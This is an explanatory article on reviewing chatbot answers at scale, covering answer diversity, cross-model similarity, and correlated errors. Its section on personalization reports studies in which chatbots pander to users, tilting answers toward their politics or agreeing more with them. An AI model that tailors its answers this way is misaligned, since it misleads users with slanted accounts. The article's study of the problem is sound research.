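# How much to review an AI model's answer when millions of people receive it

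## What it means for one model to answer millions of people

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Companies have built chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini on these models. People use them for recipes, code and letters, and also to ask about divisive issues such as taxes, immigration or the minimum wage. Someone with a question about these issues once had thousands of possible sources, written by different authors and with different faults. Now more than a billion people use the models of a handful of companies. If a model's usual reply to a question contains a mistake or leans to one side, the same fault can reach everyone who asks, and if the replies are persuasive, those people's opinions may grow more alike. Companies and regulators therefore have to decide how carefully to check such a reply, and whether to check it more carefully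 when more people will read it.

### How a model produces an answer

The program first splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, and adds it to the text. It repeats this until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that the company sets during training. The company adjusts them repeatedly until the predictions fit a vast body of text, then adjusts them further so that the replies score well with human or automated graders. After release, the weights stay the same until the company replaces that version, so a user in Leeds and a user in Lagos who open the same version get replies computed from the same weights. The company also places a block of text, the system prompt, before each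 conversation, with instructions on matters such as tone and how to handle political topics. Users of the same product largely share this prompt too.

Other inputs do differ from person to person: the wording of the question, the earlier conversation, any notes the product keeps about the user, the web pages it retrieves, and the random sampling of words. Two people will seldom get the same text word for word, but whether they get the same substance has to be measured. An essay on the web forum LessWrong, *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, describes the change as a centralization of advice. Work that many different consultants used to do has passed to a few models, each of which compresses many sources and opinions into one set of weights. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out the advantage that a fault in one set of weights can be corrected once for everyone, provided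 somebody finds it, whereas consultants who give bad advice have to be corrected one by one.

### How many people receive the answers

ChatGPT has the largest audience of any chatbot. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), dated September 29, reports 1.2 billion users a week. The company had announced reaching one billion two months earlier, less than four years after the product's launch, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

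Google reaches even more people because it puts model-written text in its search engine. AI Overviews are short summaries that appear alongside the ordinary links on the results page, and AI Mode is a conversational version of Search. AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than 1 billion, according to *I/O 2026*, the edited text of a speech that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), gave in May. The separate Gemini app had 950 million in July, Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users* reports that the app passed one billion on August 11, counting everyone who uses it across Google's ecosystem.

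Nobody can add these figures up to a number of people. EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* points out that a weekly count and a monthly count cover different periods, and that Google has not disclosed how far the audiences of its two search features overlap. Nor is the whole public in them. EconoTimes also relays a survey of 5,119 American adults that the Pew Research Center ran in February 2026, in which 49% had ever used a chatbot and about a quarter did so every day. ChatGPT was the most common choice, at 44%, ahead of Gemini at 24% and Claude, the chatbot of the company Anthropic, at 6%. Half the country, in other words, had not yet asked a chatbot anything, and those who had were mostly asking the same two. (European law works from a narrower count, the people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search feature.)

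A product's audience is also much larger than the audience of any one answer. From here on, *reach* means the number of people who receive a model's answer to a given question in a given period. An *exposure* is one showing of an answer to one person, so a person who asks twice has two exposures. If one in ten thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users asks whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, the answer has a reach of 120,000 people a week, about the print run of a large regional newspaper. If a third of them ask a second time, there are 160,000 exposures. The real proportion could be far higher or lower, and it will change over time. In the week before a vote on a minimum-wage law, reach might rise fiftyfold, to six million people, without any change to the model. A chatbot company has to forecast an answer's reach or count it afterwards, whereas a newspaper editor knows roughly how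 many copies will go out before approving an article.

Users phrase the same question in many ways, and somebody has to judge whether "Will a $20 minimum kill restaurants?" counts as the same question as a plainer one about the minimum wage. A product may also run on several models at once, in which case an answer from any one of them reaches fewer people than the product's user total suggests. Companies often give paying customers a stronger model than the free one, and more than 100 million of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report.

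### An example: the minimum wage

A *contested question* is one on which informed people disagree because the evidence is disputed, because their values differ, or both. "Does raising the minimum wage reduce employment?" is contested for both reasons, which need separate treatment.

Evidence can help answer what happens to employment after the minimum wage rises. Introductory economics predicts that employers will hire fewer workers if a minimum wage above the going rate makes them more expensive. The prediction can fail where few employers compete for the same workers. Those employers can hold pay below what the work is worth to them, so a moderate minimum wage may raise pay without reducing jobs, and may even increase them slightly. Decades of research on actual increases have not settled the question. Some studies find little or no job loss, while others find losses, often among teenagers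 and the least skilled. The effect depends heavily on how high the new minimum is compared with local wages.

That leaves room for honest disagreement, but a model can still get this part wrong. It would be false to say that every serious study finds heavy job losses, or that no study finds any. A flat "no" to someone whose city plans to double its minimum wage is misleading, because most of the research concerns much smaller rises. Each of these is an *error*, meaning a claim in an answer that the best available evidence shows to be false or misleading.

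Suppose that economists agreed on every number, and that a certain increase would give a hundred workers another two dollars an hour but put one other worker out of work (the figures are invented). One reader thinks this an excellent bargain. Another thinks it wrong to put one person out of work so that others can earn more. They accept the same facts, and no further study would show either of them to be mistaken. On this value part, a model cannot commit an error in the sense above, but its answer can have a *slant*, a tilt in framing, emphasis or omission that favours one side without any single claim being false. An answer might open with a restaurant that closed, give four sentences to lost jobs and mention higher pay in half a clause at the end, or it might do the reverse.

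Slant can also enter the part of the answer that covers the evidence, through the choice of which studies to mention. The question itself is slightly slanted, since "cost jobs" draws attention to job losses, and a model that keeps strictly to the wording will leave out pay. Slant is harder for reviewers to deal with than error. They can check a suspected error against the studies, but they have no comparable record for slant, and two careful reviewers with different politics may find the same paragraph slanted in opposite directions.

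### Newspapers, encyclopedias and search pages

One reason a chatbot's answer needs more thought than an encyclopedia entry, which can also reach a huge audience, is that the chatbot writes a new text for each person who asks, and normally nobody else sees it. Everyone who reads an encyclopedia entry or a newspaper article on the minimum wage gets the same words. A search engine only orders links to pages by many different authors, and the person chooses among them.

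Google's summaries now make the search page more like a chatbot. EconoTimes reports that Pew researchers examined 68,879 Google searches from March 2025 and found that people clicked on a conventional result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. The summaries may not have caused this gap, since they may appear more often for questions that people can settle without a click. But if they caused even part of it, some people who would have read one or two of the competing sources now read only the summary.

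The bigger difference for catching mistakes is whether outsiders can see an answer and dispute it. An economist who spots a false claim in a newspaper can point to the page and write to the editor or publish a rebuttal. Wikipedia keeps a public history of every edit, with a discussion page where editors argue. Anyone can repeat a search and open the links. The same economist cannot find out what 120,000 strangers read in their chat windows last week. She can ask the model herself, but it will generate a new answer to her wording, which is a sample of the model's behaviour and not a record of what other people received. If such a record exists, the company holds it. Publishers are not much better placed. Google lets website owners withdraw their pages from its AI search features, though they lose any traffic from those features, but a publisher who dislikes the summary of an article cannot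 edit it.

The person who receives an answer can object to it on the spot, but *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?* doubts that this achieves much. Two people who disagree can each move towards the other, whereas a user can do little to move the model, so the user does most of the adjusting. This is too strong for a single conversation, because chatbots often give way when a user pushes back. It does hold for the model's weights, which the conversation leaves unchanged, so the next person to ask gets the answer that the first one complained about. The essay adds that merging many sources into one response makes it very hard to trace where each claim came from, which takes away one of the ordinary ways for a reader to check it.

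A chatbot company can, in principle, correct a mistake faster than most publishers can. A newspaper cannot recall yesterday's copies and must print a correction, which some of the original readers will miss. A printed encyclopedia must wait for its next edition, though a Wikipedia editor needs only a minute. A search engine's operators can reorder the links but cannot rewrite the pages behind them. A chatbot company can reword its system prompt and change the answers everyone gets from that afternoon on, although changing the weights by further training takes longer. A known mistake can therefore disappear quickly, but a careless edit can introduce a new one to millions of people just as fast, and neither change comes with the public notice that a newspaper's correction gives. The change also doesn't reach people who have already read the old answer and left.

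### Monoculture, and the question of review

Researchers call dependence on a single program *algorithmic monoculture*. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) use the term for a state in which one algorithm makes all decisions of a certain type. It can also cover several algorithms that behave alike, as rival companies' chatbots may. The word comes from farming, where a farmer who plants only one crop species risks losing everything to one pest or disease, but some crops will probably survive if there are several species. Writers on computer security have drawn the same comparison. Hedden and Raghavan warn against relying on it to argue against monoculture. After working through the main objections, mostly as they apply to hiring, they conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics have supposed. Their caution is reasonable, because a company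 can change its model's answers overnight, while a farmer can't replace a crop mid-season, and one well-maintained model may do better than ten neglected ones. The comparison supports a narrower point, that a flaw in a shared model affects everyone who relies on it at the same time.

The quality of the model's answers depends on *review effort*, the time and money that people put into checking an answer, before or after release. Reviewers cannot check every answer that people receive. Pichai said that Google's systems alone were processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, and no staff could read more than a tiny fraction of that. But reviewers can test how the model responds to different wordings of a question and correct the problems they find, which benefits everyone who asks it later.

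Suppose two contested questions are equally difficult, but the answer to one reaches ten thousand people a month and the answer to the other reaches a million. If a false claim does the same harm to each reader, the second answer can do a hundred times as much harm, which seems to call for a hundred times the effort. But an economist who has reviewed the minimum-wage studies for ten thousand readers doesn't have to review them again for the other 990,000, and she will probably find less on her tenth day of checking than on her first. Should the second answer get a hundred times as much review as the first, somewhat more, or the same amount?

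## How similar the answers are from user to user

The 120,000 people who ask about the minimum wage in a week each receive a separate answer, so there is no single answer to review. A reviewer who approves one learns something about the others only if they agree in substance.

Answers can match in their wording, their claims or their stance (the side they take, if any), and a match in one doesn't guarantee a match in another. In answers about raising the minimum wage, "Most studies find little job loss" and "Employment barely fell in the bulk of the research" make nearly the same claim in different words. Two answers can make the same claims, citing the same studies, while one recommends a rise and the other advises against it. An answer about child poverty and one about staff turnover may share no claims and still both favour a rise.

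Of the ways answers can be alike, shared wording affects people's opinions least. Few readers remember an answer's sentences, and a false claim misleads people however the model phrases it. Shared claims matter most on the parts of a contested question that evidence can help answer. A shared stance matters more on the parts that depend on values, because a million different answers that reach the same conclusion still push their readers the same way.

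### How to count distinct claims

*Epistemic diversity* is the range of distinct claims or valid answers that a source gives its users. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure it for claims. They first asked each model about each topic in 200 ways, using templates such as a request for an essay. Another language model then went through each response three sentences at a time and split it into single claims.

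Next, a smaller program grouped the claims that mean the same. It put two claims together only if each follows from the other. "The increase cost jobs" follows from "The increase cost 500 restaurant jobs", but the reverse does not hold, so these would count as two claims. Finally, the researchers computed a number called Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to compare the variety of species in different places:

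D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of all claims in one group, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ sums the terms for all the groups. The exponential function, exp, reverses the logarithm, turning the sum back into a number of claims.

Suppose that every answer about the minimum wage makes one of four main claims. If each claim has a 25% share, each contributes 0.347 to the sum, the total is 1.386, and D is 4. If one claim has an 85% share and the other three have 5% each, the common claim contributes 0.138 and each rare one 0.150, for a total of about 0.587, and D is about 1.8. The model still produces four claims, but its users get less variety than they would from two equally common ones. Of the 120,000 people who ask, 102,000 receive the common claim and 6,000 receive each of the others, so an error in the common claim reaches seventeen times as many people as an error in a rare one.

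A count like this depends on how many answers are sampled. A model with a narrow range of claims soon stops producing new ones, while a more varied model keeps adding rare ones, so sampling the same number of answers from each understates the difference between them. Wright and colleagues corrected for this by estimating what share of each source's possible claims its sample covered, then reducing the more complete samples to match the coverage of the least complete one.

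### More varied than before, less varied than a web search

The study covered 27 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba, released between late 2022 and August 2025. Its 155 topics included nuclear weapons, universal basic income, the Falklands War and K-pop. The models gave 1.7 million responses, which contained about 70 million claims. For comparison, Wright and colleagues also extracted claims from the top 40 pages in a Google search for each topic.

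Diversity rose over the three years in every family of models except Alibaba's Qwen. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o, a model from a year earlier. These results are evidence against the claim that chatbots are growing steadily more uniform.

Even so, every model scored below the search pages. GPT-5 came closest, averaging 2,621 against the search pages' 3,110. The search pages were therefore 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 about 16% less diverse. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), mistakenly gives 18.7% as the second figure. The true gap is probably wider, because the search sample was the least complete and had more rare claims left to find.

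A person who asks a chatbot may still learn as much as a person who searches. Most people who search open one or two results near the top, and a single chatbot answer may well contain more distinct claims than either page. The forty pages about universal basic income have an advantage in what a whole population could come across, because a different set of authors wrote each one.

Retrieval narrowed the gap, raising the average score from about 940 to about 1,600. A model with retrieval fetches relevant web pages and then uses their text to write its answer, as Google's AI Overviews do. The benefit was larger for topics about the United States than for those about most other countries, probably because the researchers ran their searches from there and found more varied pages. The benefit also depends on people continuing to write those pages, because if models come to write most of the web,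 retrieval will supply them with claims that models wrote.

Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize more of their training text and so repeat the same material. Smaller models may also have scored higher because they made up more claims. The measure does not check whether a claim is true, so a model that invents things will score well.

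### A few standard answers where many would do

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) tested ten models on 36 prompts about well-known people in six professions, such as "Write a short article about a well-known physicist". Each model answered each prompt 100 times. Meta's Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking all 100 times. In ten answers to the same prompt, the average number of different people named ranged from 1.9 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 4 for a version of Qwen, the smallest model in the test. The study counted only valid answers, so invention cannot be the whole reason why small models give more varied answers.

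All ten models together named 121 of the 4,983 composers on Wikipedia's list, or 2%. They did best on women philosophers, naming 24% of a much shorter list. These percentages are less bad than they sound, because the prompts asked for someone well known and the lists include obscure people. Repetition within a single model is stronger evidence of similarity, and raising the randomness of the word choice barely reduced it. Two Gemini replies about a chemist, written at different settings, had different titles and prose, but both were about Antoine Lavoisier.

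The models could name more people when asked. Ten samples of a plain prompt yielded 2.9 valid names on average across all the models, while ten replies to a user who kept asking for a different person yielded 8.2. Much of the narrowness is therefore in the models' default answers, which are all that most users see.

Questions about physicists are not contested, but if the pattern carries over to questions that are, a model that could describe a dozen good studies of the minimum wage may keep citing the same two or three. A reader would have to ask for others to learn that they exist. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, argue that researchers should track which ideas disappear as well as how many. They collected climate solutions from eight families of models, sorted the solutions into 48 topics, and compared the models before and after companies trained them to give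 better replies. Earlier research suggests that this training is the main cause of narrower output. Peter and colleagues acknowledge that some narrowing is welcome, because the same training removes mistakes and abuse.

### Whether rival chatbots answer alike

If one company's chatbot always wrote about Hawking and another's always wrote about Marie Curie, the public would still hear about both. Different companies' models do differ in this way to some extent. Kirsten and colleagues found that when models had to prove a well-known theorem about prime numbers, Google's chose one method and OpenAI's chose another. But other research suggests that different models' answers have a great deal in common.

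In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They scored the similarity of the responses using embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from texts so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A score near 1 means that two texts are almost alike. For a single model, the average score among its answers to one request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

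These scores are hard to interpret because two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a rough length even when they express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) picked out pairs of answers from Jiang's data that expressed different ideas and found a typical score of 0.70 to 0.72. The lowest average scores between models are therefore about what unrelated ideas would produce. Some convergence remains after this correction, since 61% of pairs in one of Jiang's tests scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas.

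A worse defect for studying opinion is that embeddings can score contradictory statements as similar. Wright and colleagues used an embedding model to compare the statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory with the statement that he is not, and the similarity score was 0.94. By that measure, an answer that says a higher minimum wage reduces employment and an answer that denies it could count as near-duplicates.

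Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also looked directly at content, using the request for a metaphor about time that Jiang's team had made famous. They collected 750 responses from 15 newer models made by three companies and had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. Of the 617 responses that settled on one metaphor, 85% used a river, and the effective number of metaphors, calculated with the Hill-Shannon diversity formula, was 1.86. These results from real data are almost the same as the lopsided minimum-wage example above.

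Nobody knows whether people's answers would be more varied. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that usually does so may be reflecting how people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but abandoned the pilot because they suspected that most participants had used a language model. The evidence that different companies' models give very similar answers is stronger for short creative requests than for contested questions, and it lacks a human baseline. It is still a reason to doubt that a second chatbot offers an independent opinion, particularly if the models also tend to make the same errors.

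### How the question changes the answer

A chatbot's policy advice can depend on how the question is worded. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes an experiment by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović at the University of Waterloo, who wrote two versions of each policy dilemma, one with a new policy and one with an existing policy. In one dilemma, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. A chatbot advised against introducing the pauses, but advised keeping them when they were already in force.

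Across 28,800 responses from six chatbots, the advice favoured a policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. So a resident who asks whether her city should adopt a $20 minimum wage and a neighbour who asks whether it should keep one might get opposite advice.

This variation does not protect a population from a shared slant. Only 6.2% of the variation in the advice was due to which chatbot gave it, and all six products leaned towards existing policy. If nearly everyone in a country phrases the question the same way, because a particular law is or isn't already in force, nearly everyone would get advice that leans the same way.

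Language and country matter too, though the evidence is thinner. Wright and colleagues asked all their questions in English and compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims matched the English version significantly better for five countries and the local version significantly better for none. Someone who asks in English is therefore likely to get the account that English speakers give of another country's history. The study doesn't show what the same models would write in Korean or Portuguese. *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* (2025) compared three Chinese chatbots with ChatGPT and Claude and found that they diverged on politically sensitive subjects. Chinese companies work under state censorship, so that divergence reflects the choice of product at least as much as the choice of language.

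### Answers that follow the user's politics

Two people can also type the same question into the same product and get different answers, because the product has stored different things about them. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) set up ChatGPT accounts for an invented Republican and an invented Democrat. Neither account stated a party. Each held only a few opinions on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes, either in ChatGPT's memory or in the box where users can describe themselves. The researchers asked eight questions on other subjects. The Republican's answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, and the Democrat's mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. With so few questions, chance could explain some of the differences.

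A larger experiment, which MIT News reported in February 2026, used the real chat histories of people who had talked with a model for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. Researchers compared five models' replies with and without these histories. With the histories, the models were usually, though not always, more inclined to agree with the user. The biggest increase came when a model condensed the history into a profile of the user, a feature that companies are adding to more of their products.

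The most detailed evidence on politics comes from *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had one language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play a user in conversations with ChatGPT and with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The simulated user had one of five political identities, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and one of three tones: confrontational, curious or sympathetic. It never stated its ideology outright, but it argued for its views on immigration, election integrity or vaccines and tried to persuade the chatbot. The researchers ran every combination of identity and tone 100 times. At the end of each conversation, they asked the chatbot the same six factual questions.

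The chatbots moved towards endorsing the user's original view in 60% to 90% of conversations, according to the abstract of *AI Pandering*, and recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives. On the factual question of whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 US presidential election, ChatGPT gave a flat "no" to centrist and liberal users more than 85% of the time, but to users on the far right only about 60% to 70% of the time. Grok's figures ran from about 75% for liberals down to 65%. The remaining answers to conservatives typically acknowledged "concerns" before reporting that investigators had found no evidence, or said that there was no credible evidence of *widespread* fraud. Most of these answers contain no false claim, but their slant varies from user to user.

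On other subjects, the chatbots' answers hardly varied. Asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no essentially every time, whoever asked. Its explanation of global warming did not vary with the user's politics either. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots can tailor an answer only when there is room to hedge, and that a strong scientific consensus leaves little. They did not test the minimum wage, but if they are right, answers about it are more likely to be tailored than answers about vaccines. An honest answer about jobs already contains several hedges, and a model can shift the emphasis among them without saying anything untrue.

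Their figures probably overstate the effect on ordinary users. Bisbee and colleagues call them a ceiling, because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than real people do. The simulated users had also just spent a conversation trying to change the chatbot's mind, whereas many real people ask one question and leave. The researchers did rule out one innocent explanation, that the simulated users had moved towards the chatbot's views and so made it easy to agree with them. The confrontational users almost never changed their position, and the chatbot accommodated them most.

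Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that researchers almost never test the apps and websites where people chat. They usually send prompts through a programming interface, which connects software directly to the model, so most studies of similarity would have missed the effects of the product's memory of the user and its shared system prompt. Leaving out memory may make the answers look more uniform than the ones people get, while leaving out the system prompt could make them look more varied. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

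People who ask the same question may receive different versions of the answer. If a quarter of the 120,000 people who ask about the minimum wage have histories that tilt the answer, 30,000 of them receive a different version from the other 90,000. Such tilts could keep people's opinions apart instead of drawing them together, but they are no easier to check. A reviewer who tests a model in the obvious way, from a new account with no history, may miss them. In Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's small experiment, the answers to such an account overlapped most in vocabulary with those to the Democrat who had filled in the self-description box, so they would have given a reviewer little idea of what the Republican was reading.

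## Why shared errors do not cancel out

Suppose that a million people ask about the minimum wage, and that each has a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer. If they all consult different sources, and the sources err independently, about 50,000 people will get a wrong answer. That number varies little by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 220. The probability that a majority will be wrong is effectively zero (less than 10^−360,000).

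Now suppose that one model gives all of them the same answer, which again has a 5% chance of being wrong. The expected number of people with a wrong answer is still 50,000, but there is a 95% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 5% chance that all million do. The standard deviation is now about 218,000, a thousand times larger.

In both cases, a reader who asks a hundred questions can expect about five wrong answers. The cases differ in how many other people are wrong at the same time. Errors are *correlated* when they tend to occur on the same questions and in the same direction across people or models, and a single answer shared by everyone is the extreme case.

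### When it matters that people are wrong together

Correlation does not change the expected harm if each wrong answer does the same damage however many others there are. Suppose a million readers believe the answer they get about overtime pay, each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a wrong answer costs its reader $10. The expected loss is $500,000 whether the readers get separate answers or all get the same one. The shared answer usually costs nothing and occasionally costs $10 million, but for a company that answers thousands of such questions, the total loss will be close to the expected total.

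Shared errors do raise expected harm when the damage grows faster than the number of people who are wrong, as it often does in votes. Suppose the million people vote on a minimum-wage law that 540,000 of them would support if nobody got a wrong answer, and a wrong answer turns one supporter in ten against it. With independent errors, about 27,000 supporters get a wrong answer, 2,700 of them switch, and the law passes with about 537,300 votes. With a shared answer, there is a 5% chance that all 540,000 supporters get a wrong one, in which case 54,000 switch and the law fails by 486,000 votes to 514,000.

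In a very close vote, independent errors can be more likely than a shared error to change the result. If the law had only 501,000 supporters, independent errors would turn about 2,500 of them against it and defeat it almost every time, whereas the shared answer would defeat it only 5% of the time. This assumes that every wrong answer pushes people the same way. Some independent sources would exaggerate job losses and others would understate them, so many of the switches would offset each other.

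Damage can also grow faster than the number of wrong answers because fewer people remain who could correct them. If errors are independent, a reader with a wrong answer who discusses it with three friends has a 99.99% chance that at least one of them got the right one. If all four asked the same model and got the same answer, none did. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two sources. If they err with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

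p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Take one source that accepts 10% of false claims and another that accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the better source's errors all fall on claims that the other also gets wrong, the figure is 5%, ten times as high, although neither source has become less accurate. (Companies that use one model to check another run into the same problem.)

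Real populations are some way from that extreme. Half of American adults had never used a chatbot in early 2026, and many of those who had will know something about the minimum wage from work or the news. People who learned about it elsewhere can still correct the others, though their number will shrink as more people get their answers from the same place.

### How many sources a set of answers is worth

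The jury theorem of the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet shows when a majority is more reliable than an individual. If each member of a group independently answers a yes-or-no question, with the same better-than-even chance of being right, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. With a 5% individual error rate, the majority in a group of three is wrong 0.7% of the time, and in a group of eleven about six times in a million.

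The "wisdom of crowds" is a similar idea for numbers. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that nearly 800 visitors to a country fair had guessed the weight of an ox, and that their middle guess was within 1% of the truth. Some people had guessed too high and others too low, so their errors mostly cancelled out. If everyone had first read the same misleading leaflet about oxen, most of them would have been wrong in the same direction, and their errors would not have cancelled out.

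The *effective number of sources* puts a figure on how much correlation takes away. It is the number of independent sources that would be as informative as a given set of correlated ones. For n sources whose errors have a correlation of r, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Averaging n independent errors divides the variance by n. A correlation of r between the errors multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, so the average varies as much as one from a smaller number of independent sources. This effective number is n when r is 0 and one when r is 1. Between these values, adding sources raises the effective number toward 1/r but never past it, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand sources are worth less than two independent ones.

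A correlation too small to notice can matter in a large population. If the million readers' errors had a correlation of 0.01, they would average out only as well as the errors of about 100 independent readers. The standard deviation of the number of wrong answers would be about 22,000, compared with 220 if the errors were independent.

The formula assumes that all the sources are equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated, and that somebody averages the answers with equal weights. It also covers only the part of the error that varies from question to question. If every source exaggerates job losses by the same amount every time, averaging will not reduce that bias. A high effective number also doesn't mean the sources are good, so one careful economist may be more useful than ten independent guessers.

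*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) applied the formula, which it credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, to 15 freely downloadable models. The data were about 2.5 million answers to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Across the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, which makes thirty answers equivalent to 1.1 independent answers. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.591, which makes thirty equivalent to 1.65.

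Their analysis also shows that the correlation came from the error in each model's average answer to a question. A model's answers varied randomly and independently around that average, but the average itself was usually wrong. Suppose that a certain increase in the minimum wage would cut teenage employment by 1%, and that a model's estimates are scattered around 3%. Averaging ten thousand of them will give a result very close to 3%. In the experiment, averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If each model's answers had been centred on the truth, the reduction would have been more than 70%. Letting the models debate for three rounds removed 93% of the disagreement within a group but left the shared error unchanged.

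These were small models, and the leading ones presumably make smaller errors. The pattern still explains why giving chatbot users differently worded answers doesn't do much to cancel out errors. Random sampling varies the wording and may vary the claims a little too, but the claims still centre on the same answer.

### Whether different companies' models make the same mistakes

Asking a second company's chatbot would help more if it made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do, using over 350 of them. They took the models' existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. Two accurate models will agree most of the time because both are right, so the researchers counted only how often two models picked the same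 wrong option on questions both got wrong.

On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Random choice among the wrong options would have produced 33% agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

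Errors matched more often between models from the same company, but only by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on Hugging Face. They also matched more often the more accurate the two models were, even when different companies had built them on different designs. As models improve, users may get fewer wrong answers, but a second model may catch a smaller share of them. The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and nobody has repeated the test at this scale on current models.

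Kim and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their comparison with chance. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and a question may have one that attracts nearly everybody. Two students who have never met will often make the same subtraction mistake, so a shared mistake does not show that one copied from the other.

Any claim that models agree "too much" needs a baseline, an assumption about how much independent models would agree. The earlier study's baseline allowed for each model's accuracy. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) used the same leaderboards but also allowed for the difficulty of each question, treating each answer option separately to account for tempting wrong answers. (Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.) On Helm, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. On Hugging Face,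 some of the similarity remained, and it seemed to depend on which developers had made the models.

The result also depends on which models the researcher includes. When the team analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation between them vanished, because a question that all of them missed looked like a hard question. It reappeared once the analysis included other companies' models that got some of those questions right. Models that all behave alike can therefore appear independent when analysed on their own. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They advise researchers to justify their baseline in advance, try several reasonable ones, and investigate if the results conflict.

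This is a serious objection to the claim that models have become too similar, but a weaker objection to concern about their users. If a million people get the same false claim about the minimum wage, the effect on them is the same whether the models share a quirk or the question is hard for any model. The cause does affect the remedy. A company can try to remove a quirk by training its model differently, and a rival's model may not have it. But if the published evidence is misleading, both the economists and every model that learns from it may go wrong.

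### Errors in forecasts of real events

Leaderboard questions resemble school exams. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) instead used questions about world events from Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts and later find out who was right. The paper contains three studies.

In the first, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro gives about 1.3, the limit for an unlimited number of such models. Removing questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training barely changed the correlation.

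The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes the errors move together even if the forecasts have nothing in common. If an event happens, everyone who gave it less than 100% has a negative error, and if it doesn't, everyone who gave it more than 0% has a positive one. An appendix to *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) shows that the errors of unrelated forecasts have a correlation equal to the variance of the outcomes divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the forecasts. Suppose half the events happen and the forecasters choose numbers at random with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The variance is then 0.25 for the outcomes and 0.0625 for the forecasts, so the errors have a correlation of 0.8, slightly more than Spiro found.

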